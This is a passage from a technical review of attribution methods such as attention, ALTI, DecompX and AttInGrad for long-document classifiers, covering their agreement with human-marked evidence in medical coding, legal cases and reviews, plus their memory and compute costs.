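The F1 figures are probably unfair to attention. For positive evidence, random selections had a precision of 3.7%, about half the share of marked text. This suggests that the scoring also included the negative reviews, in which nothing counted as positive evidence. The attention method selects a fixed share of every review, so about half of its selections would be wrong however good its ranking was. The models with trained scores can select nothing in a negative review. Average precision doesn't appear to have this problem, because its random baseline is close to the share of marked text. By that measure, attention was slightly worse than random for both kinds of evidence.

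Bujel and colleagues explain each failure separately. Attention weights must sum to 1 over the whole text, so very few tokens can receive a high weight. This could explain the low recall but not the poor ranking, since dividing every score by the same total doesn't change their order. The older trained version failed because it trained only the highest and lowest scores in each text, so only about 5% of tokens ever received a training signal. The other scores stayed close to 1, and the model selected nearly every token, with a recall of 92% and a precision of 3.6%. Training all the scores partly fixed this.

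The sentence-by-sentence model made the largest difference. The researchers suggest that RoBERTa can learn meaningful token scores within a sentence, while Longformer models relationships across the whole text and has trouble producing useful scores for single tokens. Vector mixing offers a more specific reason. If the encoder processes only one sentence at a time, the vector for "superb" can't contain information from another paragraph, so a misplaced high score is at least in the right sentence. The last two rows of the table support this explanation, because all the scores in both models were trained in the same way.

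But long texts can't be the only problem. Bujel and colleagues ran the same test on essays by learners of English, where the label was low proficiency and the evidence was grammatical errors. In one set, the essays averaged 213 words and only 2% were longer than 512, yet Longformer's attention weights had an average precision of 13.8, below the random score of 16.7. Ferreira and colleagues also used a model built for long texts, and on short SST-2 sentences its final-layer attention was well below chance while ALTI was above it. CLS attention in this kind of model seems to be a poor guide to evidence at any length. Attention did much better on hospital records, where the final layer has a separate query for every code and information can reach the output only through that layer's attention.

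Reading sentence by sentence also made the classifier less accurate. Its F1 on the positive review task was 91.9, compared with 94.4 for ordinary Longformer, and on one set of essays it fell from 89.3 to 81.3. The gain in plausibility comes from using a different and somewhat weaker classifier, so it can't help someone who needs to explain a Longformer already in use. The experiments included no gradient or decomposition methods, which would have shown whether the evidence was missing from the Longformer's computation or only from its attention weights.

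### Human rights cases judged by a legal expert

In law, the evidence for a label is often a sequence of events rather than a phrase. For *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) trained a classifier to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation. They used 3,146 cases, averaging about 4,300 tokens and split evenly between violations and non-violations. The classifier is based on a version of BERT pre-trained on legal texts. It processes each case in chunks of up to 512 tokens and combines the chunks with another attention step. Its F1 was 0.77.

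The researchers tested two methods for extracting evidence. MaRC, an earlier method by Brinner and Zarrieß, learns a mask for each case to find a small set of tokens that supports the predicted label when kept and whose removal weakens it. Each token's weight spreads to its neighbours, so the mask tends to select connected passages. ISR scores tokens in seven ways: attention, attention times its gradient, Integrated Gradients, Input×Gradient, DeepLIFT, LIME and random scores. It forms passages from each set of scores and, for each case, keeps the set of passages whose removal changes the output most.

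Expert A read the facts of ten cases, knowing which article the court had found violated in each, and marked the passages that supported this outcome. Expert B then received only the extracted passages from each case and judged whether they supported a violation and whether they were enough to infer one. MaRC's passages failed both tests in seven of the ten cases, and ISR's failed both in nine.

Many passages made no sense on their own. They included nouns without verbs, isolated dates and clauses that broke off just before the important fact. In one case about a flat in Moscow, ISR produced 25 fragments, such as "agreement . 7 . on". More than half contained the full stop and number that mark a new paragraph. This resembles the punctuation problem in the medical coding model, though it isn't clear which of ISR's seven scoring methods caused it.

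A shortage of text can't explain the failures, since MaRC extracted 5,183 tokens from the ten cases and Expert A marked only 3,959. But MaRC's 168 passages averaged 31 tokens, while Expert A's 91 averaged 44 and kept the events in order. MaRC might have done better if it had highlighted whole sentences. Expert B's task was also a much stricter test than an overlap score. Expert B had to infer a violation from the fragments alone, whereas a coder who sees "hypertension" highlighted can check the surrounding text.

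Namazov and colleagues conclude that the classifier's reasons for predicting violations differ substantially from those of legal experts. That conclusion holds only if the extracted passages are faithful, which the masking tests only partly support. The table gives some of their results, normalized so that higher is better for both measures.

| Method | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
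| Random scores | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Attention | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| LIME | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| Attention × its gradient | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 |

Attention and Integrated Gradients were no more faithful than random scores, though both had been far better than random on the hospital records. When a method that does no better than random highlights nonsense, the classifier may have used better evidence that the method failed to find. MaRC scores much higher, partly because it searches for masks that do well on essentially these two tests. ISR also selects passages by the effect of removing them, which probably explains why it does better on comprehensiveness than on sufficiency.

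A further test removed the same share of top-scored tokens for every method and retrained the classifier on what was left. Attention performed best, and ISR did better than MaRC. Because the faithfulness tests disagree so much, the experts' verdict is strong evidence that the highlights were useless to a lawyer, but weaker evidence about how the classifier reached its predictions.

Expert time is the main obstacle to a larger study, since judging only ten cases cost thousands of euros. Namazov and colleagues also tried using language models as judges, but the best agreement with Expert B on whether the passages were enough was a kappa of 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.71). They didn't measure how far the methods' passages overlapped with Expert A's, so their results can't be compared directly with an F1 score on hospital records.

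### Newer coding systems and the missing decomposition results

Two newer studies of medical coding compare human marks with evidence written out by large language models. In *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (2025), Gemini 2 Flash reached a token F1 of 30.1 over whole documents, or 37.3 when matches could be anywhere in the text. CAML, an older coding model with a single attention layer, reached only 3.1 and 6.5. This gap may exaggerate CAML's weakness, because the study took its 200 top-ranked tokens in each document. If a document had 30 marked tokens, even a perfect ranking would have an F1 of only 26.

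*From Documents to Spans* trains a language model on short passages of evidence as well as whole documents, and tests it on MDACE. With this training, 74.5% of the comparisons between the model's evidence and the coders' spans counted as hits when any overlap was enough, and 54.2% did when the intersection over union had to exceed 0.5. Without the training on passages, the stricter rate was 47.0%. More than 98% of the model's quotations appeared word for word in the record. These results are promising for coders who need to check a code, but such a model generates its evidence as additional text, so a correct quotation doesn't show that the passage influenced the choice of code. The scores can't be compared directly with AttInGrad's because the measures differ.

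Research on attribution methods for long records still uses AttInGrad. *The Anatomy of Evidence*, for example, applies it to the same MDACE records. In 2024, Edin and colleagues suggested that future work try methods that use every encoder layer, naming GlobEnc and DecompX as candidates. The closest available result for ALTI and DecompX is still Ferreira and colleagues' test on 50 Yelp reviews, which averaged 84 tokens.

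*FrugalPrompt* (2025) runs DecompX and GlobEnc on long inputs to shorten prompts for language models. It splits the text into sentences, scores each one separately with a BERT-style model, and joins the scores in their original order. This avoids the 512-token limit, but DecompX's scores then add up to the classifier's output for each sentence, not for the document. A word in a sentence that the classifier classifies as strongly positive could therefore outrank the word that decided the label of the whole review. The procedure also misses evidence that depends on another sentence, such as a diagnosis that a later note rules out.

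Decomposition might help on hospital records. Attention seems to fail there mainly because information from a diagnosis ends up at a nearby comma, and ALTI and DecompX are designed to trace such information back to its source. Both also estimate the residual connection from the actual vectors, which should avoid much of the blurring that made rollout inaccurate. But neither gives a token credit for directing attention, and a small error in each layer could spread the scores over enough neighboring words to matter when the evidence is only two tokens long. Their results on short reviews can't show which of these effects would be larger.

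## What do ALTI and DecompX cost on long inputs, and how do they fail?

ALTI can run on a 6,000-token hospital record with modest hardware. DecompX in its usual form would need more memory than one GPU has for such a record, unless the classifier reads the text in separate chunks. A backward pass gives nearly the same scores as DecompX with far fewer resources. The memory and computation figures are calculations unless a named source reports a measurement. The calculations assume a model the size of base BERT, with 12 layers, 12 heads, 768-dimensional vectors and 4 bytes per number.

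### One vector for every pair of tokens

For $N$ tokens and vectors of width $d$, DecompX keeps $N$ parts at each of $N$ positions, so it stores $N^2d$ numbers per layer. With $d = 768$ and 4 bytes per number, 512 tokens take 512 × 512 × 768 × 4 bytes, or about 0.8 GB, and 6,000 tokens take 111 GB. The feed-forward network widens every part from 768 numbers to 3,072, so memory briefly rises fourfold.

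| What a program holds for one layer | 512 tokens | 6,000 tokens, read whole | 6,000 tokens in 12 chunks of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DecompX: one vector per pair | 0.8 GB | 111 GB | 9.7 GB |
| DecompX: inside the feed-forward network | 3.2 GB | 442 GB | 39 GB |
| ALTI: one share per pair | 1 MB | 144 MB | 13 MB |
| Attention weights of all heads | 13 MB | 1.7 GB | 151 MB |

A program can avoid the fourfold peak in memory use because the feed-forward network processes each position separately. If the program holds the ordinary and widened parts in memory together, an 80 GB GPU runs out at about 2,300 tokens. The 24 GB GPU that Modarressi and colleagues used would run out at about 1,250, which is still well above BERT's limit of 512. They give no running times, but they say limited resources kept them from testing GPT-2 and T5.

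The computation grows just as fast. An ordinary forward pass needs about $N(12d^2+2Nd)$ multiplications per layer, where the first term comes from the learned matrices and the second from attention. DecompX sends every part through the value, output and feed-forward matrices, but needs no new queries or keys. Each head then mixes $N$ parts at every position where it used to mix one vector. This takes about $N^2(10d^2+Nd)$ multiplications, so the cost in forward passes is

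$$N\cdot\frac{10d+N}{12d+2N}$$

This comes to about 410 forward passes for 512 tokens and 3,900 for 6,000.

DecompX's computation splits the vector at every position, though a BERT classifier uses only the one at CLS. Other tasks can use more of the result. For example, Modarressi and colleagues point out that one run could explain both the start and the end of the answer that a question-answering model extracts from a text.

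### ALTI one row at a time

ALTI needs one number per pair of tokens, and a program doesn't have to store even those. Only the CLS row of the final product matters. The program can start with the CLS shares in the last layer and work downwards:

$$r^{(l-1)}_j=\sum_i r^{(l)}_i\,c^{(l)}_{ij}$$

Here $r^{(l)}_i$ is the credit that position $i$ holds above layer $l$, and $c^{(l)}_{ij}$ is the share of position $j$ in the vector at position $i$. For each $i$, the program computes one row of shares, adds the row's contribution to a running total and discards the row. At 6,000 tokens, the vector parts used to compute one row take 18 MB. The program also needs the vectors that entered each layer during the forward pass, which take about 220 MB for the whole model.

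ALTI's arithmetic amounts to less than one extra forward pass at 512 tokens and about four at 6,000. The added running time would probably be longer than that, because GPUs multiply matrices much faster than they add up the absolute differences in ALTI's distance. A program that computes the parts for all pairs before reducing them to shares briefly needs the same 111 GB of memory as DecompX.

### Chunks, sparse attention and fused kernels

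Many classifiers for long documents encode the text in chunks and combine the results at the end. The model for human rights cases read chunks of up to 512 tokens. The RoBERTa encoder in the medical coding model presumably also works in chunks, since RoBERTa accepts no more than 512 tokens at once. A token in one chunk can't affect the vectors in another, so DecompX's parts for pairs of tokens in different chunks are all zero, and leaving them out doesn't change the result. Memory then grows with $N$ times the chunk length. The whole record needs about 10 GB with chunks of 512 tokens and 2.4 GB with chunks of 128.

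The program doesn't have to hold all the chunks together either. It can run the classifier normally to get the final attention weights over the whole record, and then decompose one chunk at a time. In the coding model, token $k$'s part of the vector for code $j$ is

$$\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{chunk of }k} a_{ji}\,x_{i\leftarrow k}W_V$$

where $a_{ji}$ is the final attention weight and $x_{i\leftarrow k}$ is token $k$'s part of the encoder's output at position $i$. Memory stays near 0.8 GB, or 3.2 GB inside the feed-forward network, and the computation falls from 3,900 forward passes to about 410. So memory is no reason to leave DecompX out of a comparison on hospital records, if the encoder works this way.

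Chunking is exact only when the classifier itself reads in chunks. If the classifier reads the whole text at once, chunking changes its computation, and the scores apply to the changed computation rather than the original.

Sparse attention helps ALTI much more than DecompX. In a Longformer with a window of 512 tokens, ALTI has about 3 million shares per layer for a 6,000-token text, compared with 36 million under full attention. But every token exchanges information with CLS, so after two layers each position can contain something from the whole document. DecompX therefore still needs a part for nearly every pair of tokens, and sparse attention saves it some work in the attention heads but almost no memory.

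Attention scores, rollout, ALTI and DecompX all need the attention weights, but fused attention kernels compute the attention output in small blocks and never store the full table of weights. Storing the weights for all 12 layers would take 21 GB for a 6,000-token input processed whole. A program can recompute them from the queries and keys, one row at a time, which takes little extra arithmetic but requires custom code.

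Gradient methods work with fused kernels without modification. Relevance propagation with constant attention weights should need only a small change. Arras and colleagues implement it by treating certain values as constants during the backward pass. Treating the queries and keys as constants has the same effect as fixing the attention weights, and doesn't require access to those weights.

### Gradients and masking for comparison

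The next table compares the methods on a 6,000-token record with 14 codes, the average in the MDACE test set. One forward pass gives the probabilities of all codes, but each code needs its own backward pass.

| Method | Record read whole | Record in chunks of 512 |
|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient, AttInGrad, LRP, AttnLRP | 1 forward, 14 backward | the same |
| Integrated Gradients, 100 steps | 100 forward, 1,400 backward | the same |
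| ALTI | 1 forward, plus arithmetic worth about 4 | 1 forward, plus arithmetic worth about 1 |
| DecompX | about 3,900 forward | about 410 forward |
| Occlusion | 6,001 forward | about 510 forward, if the program re-encodes only the changed chunk |

Edin and colleagues measured a time of about 45 minutes per record for LIME and KernelSHAP on an A100 GPU, using a standard software library. At that rate, the 61 test records take about 46 hours for one trained classifier and 19 days for all ten.

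DecompX's rule for biases requires a program to keep all the parts in memory at once, because a token's share of a bias depends on every other token's part at the same position. Without biases, the program can compute each token's part separately, using only 18 MB at a time. A backward pass can then also produce the same scores, as the equivalence with relevance propagation implies. Since biases barely changed DecompX's masking results, the backward pass is the obvious choice for long documents. DecompX would become competitive only for explaining hundreds or thousands of codes together.

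Arras and colleagues' version of AttnLRP was 1.83 to 1.98 times as fast as the original software on base BERT and 1.54 to 1.61 times as fast on a Llama model with a billion parameters. These are medians over 1,000 sentences of about 28 tokens, measured on two types of GPU. The sentences are too short to show how either version would scale to a hospital record.

### From vectors to single numbers

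A method that needs little compute can still give wrong scores. ALTI most obviously loses information when it reduces each part to a single number after every layer.

Experiments have measured this loss only indirectly. The DecompX ablations compared carrying vectors through the layers with GlobEnc, whose length-based shares are weaker than ALTI's. Comparing ALTI with full DecompX doesn't isolate the loss either, because DecompX also includes the feed-forward networks, biases and classification head. A fair test would carry DecompX's vectors through the attention blocks alone and score them at the end with ALTI's distance.

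### Do the scores flatten with depth?

ALTI multiplies one matrix of shares per layer, and each multiplication can shrink the differences between tokens' scores. If every position keeps a share $1-m$ of its own vector and takes the rest evenly from the whole text, each layer multiplies the difference between any two tokens' scores by $1-m$. At $m = 0.19$, the mixing that Kobayashi and colleagues measured in BERT, the eleven layers below the last one would reduce a difference to about 10% of its original size.

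Uniform blurring doesn't change the ranking, though, because every score shrinks towards the same average. It wouldn't affect precision at 5, and would cause trouble mainly when one threshold has to serve many codes and records. Uneven blurring is worse because it can change the ranking. If ALTI estimates that the position of "hypertension" takes 19% of its vector from the previous word in every layer, and that the previous word keeps all of its own, the previous word has more credit than "hypertension" after four layers. This is correct if the information came from the previous word. But if the true share was 10% per layer, "hypertension" should have kept 31% of the credit after eleven layers, and ALTI would leave it with 10%.

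A longer document has more tokens that small errors can rank above two words of evidence. It doesn't make errors compound more across layers, because the number of layers stays the same.

In Arras and colleagues' subject–verb tests, scores did not always flatten as models got deeper. One measure was the share of all positive scores that fell on the verb's subject. For ALTI-Logit, which uses the same products of shares, this measure rose from 0.34 on the 12-layer GPT-2 Small to 0.40 on the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, but fell slightly between the two Llama models, from 0.29 to 0.27. Between base and large BERT, it fell from 0.21 to 0.19 for relevance propagation with constant attention, but it also fell for plain gradients, from 0.25 to 0.18. Scores were already widely spread in the shallower models, however. On base BERT, even AttnLRP put only 26% of its positive scores on the subject, in sentences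 of about 28 tokens.

### Large parts that cancel

Parts can be much larger than the vector they add up to, and the more closely they cancel, the more layer normalization enlarges them. Suppose two tokens' parts are (6, −6) and (−5, 5). Their sum, (1, −1), has a standard deviation of 1, so normalization leaves everything unchanged. If the second part were (−5.5, 5.5), the sum would be (0.5, −0.5). Normalization would divide by 0.5, making the parts (12, −12) and (−11, 11), while the output would still be (1, −1).

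In DecompX, the enlarged parts continue to the next layer. The activation function can't enlarge them further, because the straight line that DecompX substitutes for GELU always has a slope between 0 and 1. But one token could still end with a score of +40 and another with −38 when the logit is only 2. A 5% error in either score would then be about as large as the logit.

Cancellation could be worse on longer inputs. If the scores of $N$ tokens were similar in size and random in sign, their absolute values would add up to about $\sqrt N$ times the size of their sum. That ratio is about 5 for a 28-token sentence and 77 for a 6,000-token record. Real scores aren't random, so this estimate is only a reason to measure the ratio, which is the sum of the absolute scores divided by the logit. A ratio near 1 rules out much cancellation in the final scores, while a high ratio suggests that small errors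 could reorder the tokens.

Cancellation can leave ALTI with no valid scores. For example, the parts (5, 0) and (−4, 1) add up to an output of (1, 1), which has an L1 norm of 2. Each part is at an L1 distance of 5 from the output. Because this distance exceeds the norm, neither token gets any credit, and the formula divides zero by zero. If the software returns zeros here, all the credit that reaches this position is lost.

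### What happened in vision models

Something similar has happened in image classifiers. *SkipPLUS* (Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2024) applied attribution methods for text to vision transformers, which treat small patches of an image as tokens. On the ViT Base model, ALTI gave nearly every patch a score of zero and did worse than random scores. On EVA Large, it was competitive with the other methods.

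Mehri and colleagues call this problem vanishing attributions. They say it comes from repeatedly multiplying small numbers and, in ALTI, from the rule that sets distant parts to zero. Multiplication alone can't fully explain it in ALTI, because the shares at each position sum to 1 and so do the rows of their product. The credit must either have reached positions where every part was set to zero or have stayed with CLS. The zeroing rule can't explain every case either, because GlobEnc has no such rule and its scores still vanished on EVA Large, though not on ViT Base.

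DecompX had a different fault. Its scores were noisy when it traced the prediction back to the first layer, and much clearer when it stopped at a later one. Stopping at layer $l$ means treating the vectors $x_l$ that enter this layer as the input, and crediting each one entirely to the patch at its position. As the best stopping point was hard to choose, Mehri and colleagues added up the scores from several:

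$$\text{SkipPLUS}_i=\sum_{l=\lceil L/2\rceil}^{L-1}A_i(f_l,x_l)$$

Here $f_l$ is the network from layer $l$ onwards, $L$ is the number of layers, and $A_i$ is the score a method such as DecompX gives position $i$. PLUS is the version that includes every layer.

They tested both versions by removing or inserting patches in 5,000 photographs and 2,000 bone X-rays. They also measured how well the highest scores fell inside the outline of an object in 5,000 photographs, which resembles a comparison with human rationales. DecompX with SkipPLUS beat all the other methods, including ordinary DecompX, by a clear margin, except when they inserted patches into EVA Large's input, where it was close to the best.

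Mehri and colleagues left text models to future work, and there is reason to doubt that the gain would fully carry over. SkipPLUS ignores all the mixing in the first half of the network. In a photograph of a newt, the vector for one patch probably contains a lot of information from neighboring patches of the newt, so credit given to the wrong patch often still falls inside the animal's outline. But in a hospital record, credit that shifts from "hypertension" to the comma after it misses the marked evidence completely.

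Trying SkipPLUS on text would take little compute. With 12 layers, running DecompX from each of the last six starting points means processing 21 layers in total, compared with 12 for ordinary DecompX. Without biases, one backward pass provides the gradients at all six starting points, so SkipPLUS would add almost no compute, even on a long record.

### Tokens that direct attention, and evidence for other labels

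In "denies chest pain", the word "denies" might stop a head from attending to "pain". ALTI and DecompX would give "denies" no credit for this, because their algorithms hold the attention weights constant. The closest measurement of this limitation, the subject–verb comparison of relevance propagation with and without constant weights, gave opposite results for different models. An attribution that includes more of the computation may therefore still be less accurate. No one has measured how often tokens that redirect attention matter in long documents.

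ALTI also gives each token the same score for every label, a limitation that *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* acknowledges. In a long mixed review, ALTI would score both praise and complaints high, whichever label the model chose, while DecompX can separate them. Mehri and colleagues left ALTI and GlobEnc out of their comparison of maps for photographs containing both a zebra and an elephant because neither method's scores depend on the label.

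It is less clear how much this lowers agreement with people, because the comparison on marked film reviews discarded DecompX's signs. The problem should be smaller on hospital records, because ALTI could start from the coding model's separate attention weights for each code and trace each code to different parts of the record. Its scores would still have no sign.

### Biases without an owner

Any rule for dividing a bias among the tokens is a convention. Modarressi and colleagues chose theirs partly because comparing only the directions of the tokens' vectors could assign some of the bias to padding tokens, whose vectors have almost zero norm.

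In one published example, including biases changed the signs of the token scores but not their ranking. The signs matter if a researcher sets negative scores to zero before comparing them with human marks. In a long document, thousands of filler tokens also receive small shares, which together could make up much of the logit. This effect follows from the rule but still needs to be measured directly.

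Biases can distort ALTI too, even though it never divides them among the tokens. ALTI measures the distance of each token's part from the full output, which includes the biases. Without a bias, two tokens with parts (3, 0) and (0, 1) get shares of 0.75 and 0.25. Adding a bias of (−4, 0) changes the output to (−1, 1). The first part is then too far from the output and its share falls to 0, while the second's rises to 1, although neither part has changed.

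### Scoring spans before tokens

Most of a long record is irrelevant to any one code, so a program can save work by scoring large units first. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) does this with perturbation methods. Its procedure, MExGen, divides a text into units such as sentences and scores each one. It then splits a unit into phrases or words only if its score is among the top $k$ and above a threshold. The simplest version removes one unit at a time. Another, C-LIME, fits a regression as LIME does, but removes only a few units together and uses perhaps five or ten samples per unit, while LIME's default is thousands of samples in total.

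Suppose a 6,000-token record has 300 sentences of 20 tokens each. Removing each sentence once takes 300 forward passes and gives sentence scores for every code. Splitting the three highest-scoring sentences into words takes 60 more passes per code, or 840 for 14 codes if no two codes share a sentence. The total, 1,140 passes, is less than a fifth of what occlusion needs.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested the procedure on summarization and question answering, and measured how much the output changed when they removed the top-scored text. The table shows three of their eight combinations of model and dataset, and higher values are better. Partition SHAP had at least as many model runs as MExGen.

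| Model and task | C-LIME | One unit at a time | Partition SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBART, short news summaries | 13.6 | 13.1 | 9.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, questions about a passage | 56.4 | 54.9 | 38.5 |
| Flan-UL2, longer news summaries | 32.1 | 32.1 | 33.2 |

Partition SHAP was ahead only in the last of these combinations. C-LIME also did clearly better than ordinary LIME with the same units and number of runs. These results concern faithfulness for generated text, so they don't show whether the method would find the words that coders mark.

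Redundant evidence is especially likely to be missed when the first step removes whole sentences. If a record mentions hypertension in four sentences, removing any one of them may have no effect. All four could then score near zero, and the procedure would never examine the words inside them.

Decomposition can use the same shortcut without removing anything. DecompX doesn't require each part to belong to a single token, so a program could keep one part per sentence. With 300 sentences, memory for the 6,000-token record falls from 111 GB to 5.5 GB, and computation also falls to a twentieth. A second run could split the three highest-scoring sentences into their 60 tokens and treat the rest of the record as one unit, using about 1.1 GB. A sentence's score is exactly the sum of its tokens' scores when there are no biases, but can differ a little when there are, because the rule for dividing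 biases among the parts uses absolute values.

Summing scores can also hide evidence. If "not" scores 1.5 for a negative label and "funny" scores −1.4, the sentence containing them scores only 0.1 and the program may skip it. Shorter units reduce this risk when the opposing words fall in different phrases, but "not funny" would probably stay in one phrase.

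## Does agreement with human evidence show that an attribution is right?

A perfectly faithful attribution agrees with people only as far as the classifier relies on the words they mark. A correct attribution for the rating-based classifier in the invented film review would therefore score badly. Agreement can also be low because annotators overlooked evidence. A low score alone doesn't show whether the cause is the classifier, the annotations or the attribution method.

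### Predicting from the marked words alone

Carton and colleagues tested human rationales by masking words, as researchers normally do to test attribution methods. They trained four types of classifier, from logistic regression to RoBERTa, on six datasets, then either removed the marked words or kept only those words. Removing them lowered RoBERTa's probability for its predicted label by an average of 0.3 to 0.5, depending on the dataset, so the marked words contain much of what RoBERTa uses. But on five of the six datasets, the marked words alone were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or a random forest, although RoBERTa was the most accurate classifier.

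A fall in probability can mean that the marks leave out evidence, or that a string of isolated words is unlike the training data. To separate these explanations, the researchers also trained RoBERTa on the marked words alone. This raised its accuracy on marked words in four of the six datasets, especially e-SNLI, so unfamiliar input was part of the problem. In four datasets, RoBERTa with at least one of the two kinds of training was more accurate on the marked words alone than ordinary RoBERTa was on the full text. By this standard, the marks were good for film reviews, FEVER and MultiRC (questions that take several sentences to answer), mixed for e-SNLI, and poor for SST and personal attacks.

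Single examples show both kinds of failure. One FEVER claim gives an album's release year, and the annotator mistakenly left the album's title unmarked. Sufficiency, which runs from 0 to 1 in this study, was 0.005. In an e-SNLI pair, one sentence has a man who "sits" on a couch and the other has him "laying" on it. The annotator made no mistake in marking just those two words, since they are enough for a person to see the contradiction, but sufficiency was 0.002.

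Carton and colleagues then removed randomly chosen words from each rationale, a few percent at a time, and repeated both tests. In the comprehensiveness test, the words that leave the rationale go back into the text that the classifier reads. If the marked words are redundant, a few of them are enough to restore the prediction, and comprehensiveness falls quickly. If they work only in combination, one returned word restores little. The two curves together distinguish four kinds of rationale:

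| Marked words | Sufficiency as words leave | Comprehensiveness as words leave |
|---|---|---|
| Few, and each one informative | Falls fast | Falls fast |
| Redundant | Falls slowly | Falls fast |
| Mostly irrelevant | Falls slowly | Falls slowly |
| Dependent on one another | Falls fast | Falls slowly |

Marks in film reviews, SST and personal attacks were redundant, most of all in film reviews. Marks in e-SNLI and MultiRC depended on one another. Both curves fell fast for FEVER. The researchers attribute this to irrelevant words, though in their own key that pattern indicates short, informative rationales.

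A classifier can label a film review correctly from two of its ten marked phrases, so a faithful attribution may have low recall against the human marks. Precision among the top few tokens is a fairer measure for such reviews. On e-SNLI, by contrast, a method that finds "sits" but not "laying" has missed half of the reason for the label.

### What two teams of coders marked

The human marks in MDACE can be checked directly, because the evidence one team marked as sufficient should lie inside the evidence the other marked as complete. *The Anatomy of Evidence* tests this on the 118 notes that both teams annotated. The "sufficient" evidence was a subset of the "complete" evidence for only 55 of the 331 codes the teams had in common, or 17%.

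One extra word at the edge of a span is enough to fail this test, and the paper counts strict subsets, which may exclude cases where both teams marked exactly the same words. The teams also followed different coding rules. Even so, marks that were meant to be complete evidently leave out much of what another professional accepts as evidence.

Some of the spans that human coders mark would not justify the code by themselves. One coder marked "in the distant past" as evidence for a history of nicotine dependence, though the phrase mentions neither nicotine nor smoking. The 20 spans marked for that code had 19 different wordings, while the 133 marked for essential hypertension had 8. Agreement with human marks is probably easier to reach on codes like hypertension, whatever the quality of the attribution.

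Another way to handle disagreement between annotators is to keep it in the score. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) uses marks between 0 and 1 for hate speech, so a word can count as partial evidence. In the masking tests, it scales each token's embedding instead of deleting the token. If a word has a mark of 0.7, the comprehensiveness test keeps 30% of its embedding and the sufficiency test keeps 70%. This avoids an arbitrary majority vote, though shrunken embeddings are also inputs that the classifier wasn't trained on.

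### How close is close enough?

The researchers behind *The Anatomy of Evidence* assume that an attribution often only has to guide a coder to the right place in the record. They therefore sort highlights into five groups:

- **Exact match.** The highlighted tokens are the marked tokens.
- **Proximate match.** Every marked span contains at least one highlighted token, and any other highlighted tokens lie within a window of ten tokens.
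- **Partial match.** Some tokens overlap, but the method missed a span or highlighted something outside the window.
- **No match.** No highlighted token is in a marked position.
- **Empty.** No score reached the threshold.

Suppose a coder marked "chronic kidney disease" once in a record. If the attribution method highlights all three words, the match is exact, and if it highlights only "kidney", the match is proximate. Highlighting "kidney" and also "dialysis" two pages later is a partial match. If the method highlights only "CKD" elsewhere in the record, there is no match, even though a coder would readily accept it as evidence.

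The researchers applied AttInGrad to two of the coding models from the earlier comparison on hospital records, one trained on marked evidence and one trained without it. For the first model, AttInGrad highlighted at least one marked token in roughly 80% of cases, although exact matches were much rarer. Two of the researchers then compared the highlighted and marked words in the cases with no match. The words had the same meaning in 46% of these cases for the first model and 53% for the second. Counting these cases as matches would raise the first model's total to nearly 90%.

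These figures are generous. A method that highlighted the whole record would always hit a marked token, so interpreting the 80% requires knowing how much text was highlighted. The researchers chose the two models for their good explanation scores, and AttInGrad's scores vary considerably between training runs. They also judged meaning without the surrounding text, so a highlighted "hypertension" would count as a match even if the full sentence were "no history of hypertension". They recommend that medical experts repeat this step.

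Some of the remaining mismatches may be correct attributions. The models highlighted "ACE" (from a type of blood pressure drug) along with "hypertension", "acyclovir" along with "shingles", and, for depressive disorder, "anxiety" along with "depression". Doctors prescribe the same drug for different conditions, so a drug doesn't establish a diagnosis, and a coder may be right not to mark it. But a classifier trained on thousands of records could easily learn that patients with shingles receive acyclovir. If it did, the highlight correctly shows what the model used, even though it isn't valid evidence for the code.

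A good match is also weak evidence that the classifier gave the code a high probability. In the model trained on marks, the average probability was 0.61 for exact matches, 0.69 for partial matches and 0.47 when nothing matched, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.4. The number of highlighted words was more informative, because across all 50 models in the study, the classifier was more likely to have missed the code when AttInGrad highlighted only a few words.

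### Training a classifier to match the marks

If agreement shows that a classifier depends on the right words, then training it to agree should change the words it depends on. Ferreira and colleagues tested this with a common training method that minimizes

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{label}}+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{marks}}$$

The first term penalizes wrong labels, and the second penalizes the difference between one attribution method's scores and the human marks, weighted by $\lambda$. The researchers trained on SST with one attribution method in the second term, then checked the classifier with the others. If the classifier really depends more on the marked words, the other methods should show it too.

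The table gives the area under the ROC curve on SST, where chance is 50, for four ways of training the same model.

| Attribution method | Labels only | Labels, plus marks on final attention | Labels, with rollout forced to match | Marks on final attention, no labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final-layer attention | 35.6 | 78.6 | 63.2 | 89.0 |
| Attention rollout | 27.9 | 27.9 | 89.1 | 29.6 |
| Input×Gradient | 50.7 | 50.6 | 67.6 | 53.2 |
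| ALTI | 59.0 | 64.5 | 87.9 | 78.2 |
| DecompX with the head | 58.5 | 58.4 | 76.9 | 52.0 |

Training the final layer's attention more than doubled that layer's agreement with the human marks, but agreement for Input×Gradient and DecompX didn't change. When the researchers examined each layer separately, only the top one agreed better with the marks. The classifier had apparently learned to put its final attention weights on the marked words while its lower layers kept using the same evidence. Similarly, for the coding model in Edin and colleagues' study, agreement clearly improved for attention but barely improved for gradients.

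Forcing rollout to match the marks changed every method's scores, because rollout covers all the layers and leaves fewer places in the model for other evidence. But it also lowered the macro-averaged F1 for the labels from 94.4 to 91.1. Forcing Input×Gradient to match instead lowered F1 on full film reviews, which were not in the training data, from 91.0 to 75.8, with a standard deviation of 15 points between runs. A classifier that depends more on the words people mark can therefore perform worse.

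The last column gives the strongest reason for caution about agreement scores. This model received no training on the labels, so it had learned no prediction to explain. ALTI still agreed with people better on this model (78.2) than on the trained classifier (59.0). More of the CLS vector may well have come from the marked words, as ALTI indicates, but the model had never learned to use that vector for sentiment. DecompX's agreement fell to 52.0, close to chance, so it seems harder to inflate in this way.

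Ferreira and colleagues couldn't run ALTI or DecompX on the full film reviews because their adapted versions of the original code ran out of memory or took too long on an A100 GPU, even with only two texts at a time. It is therefore unknown whether the results for these two methods hold on long documents.

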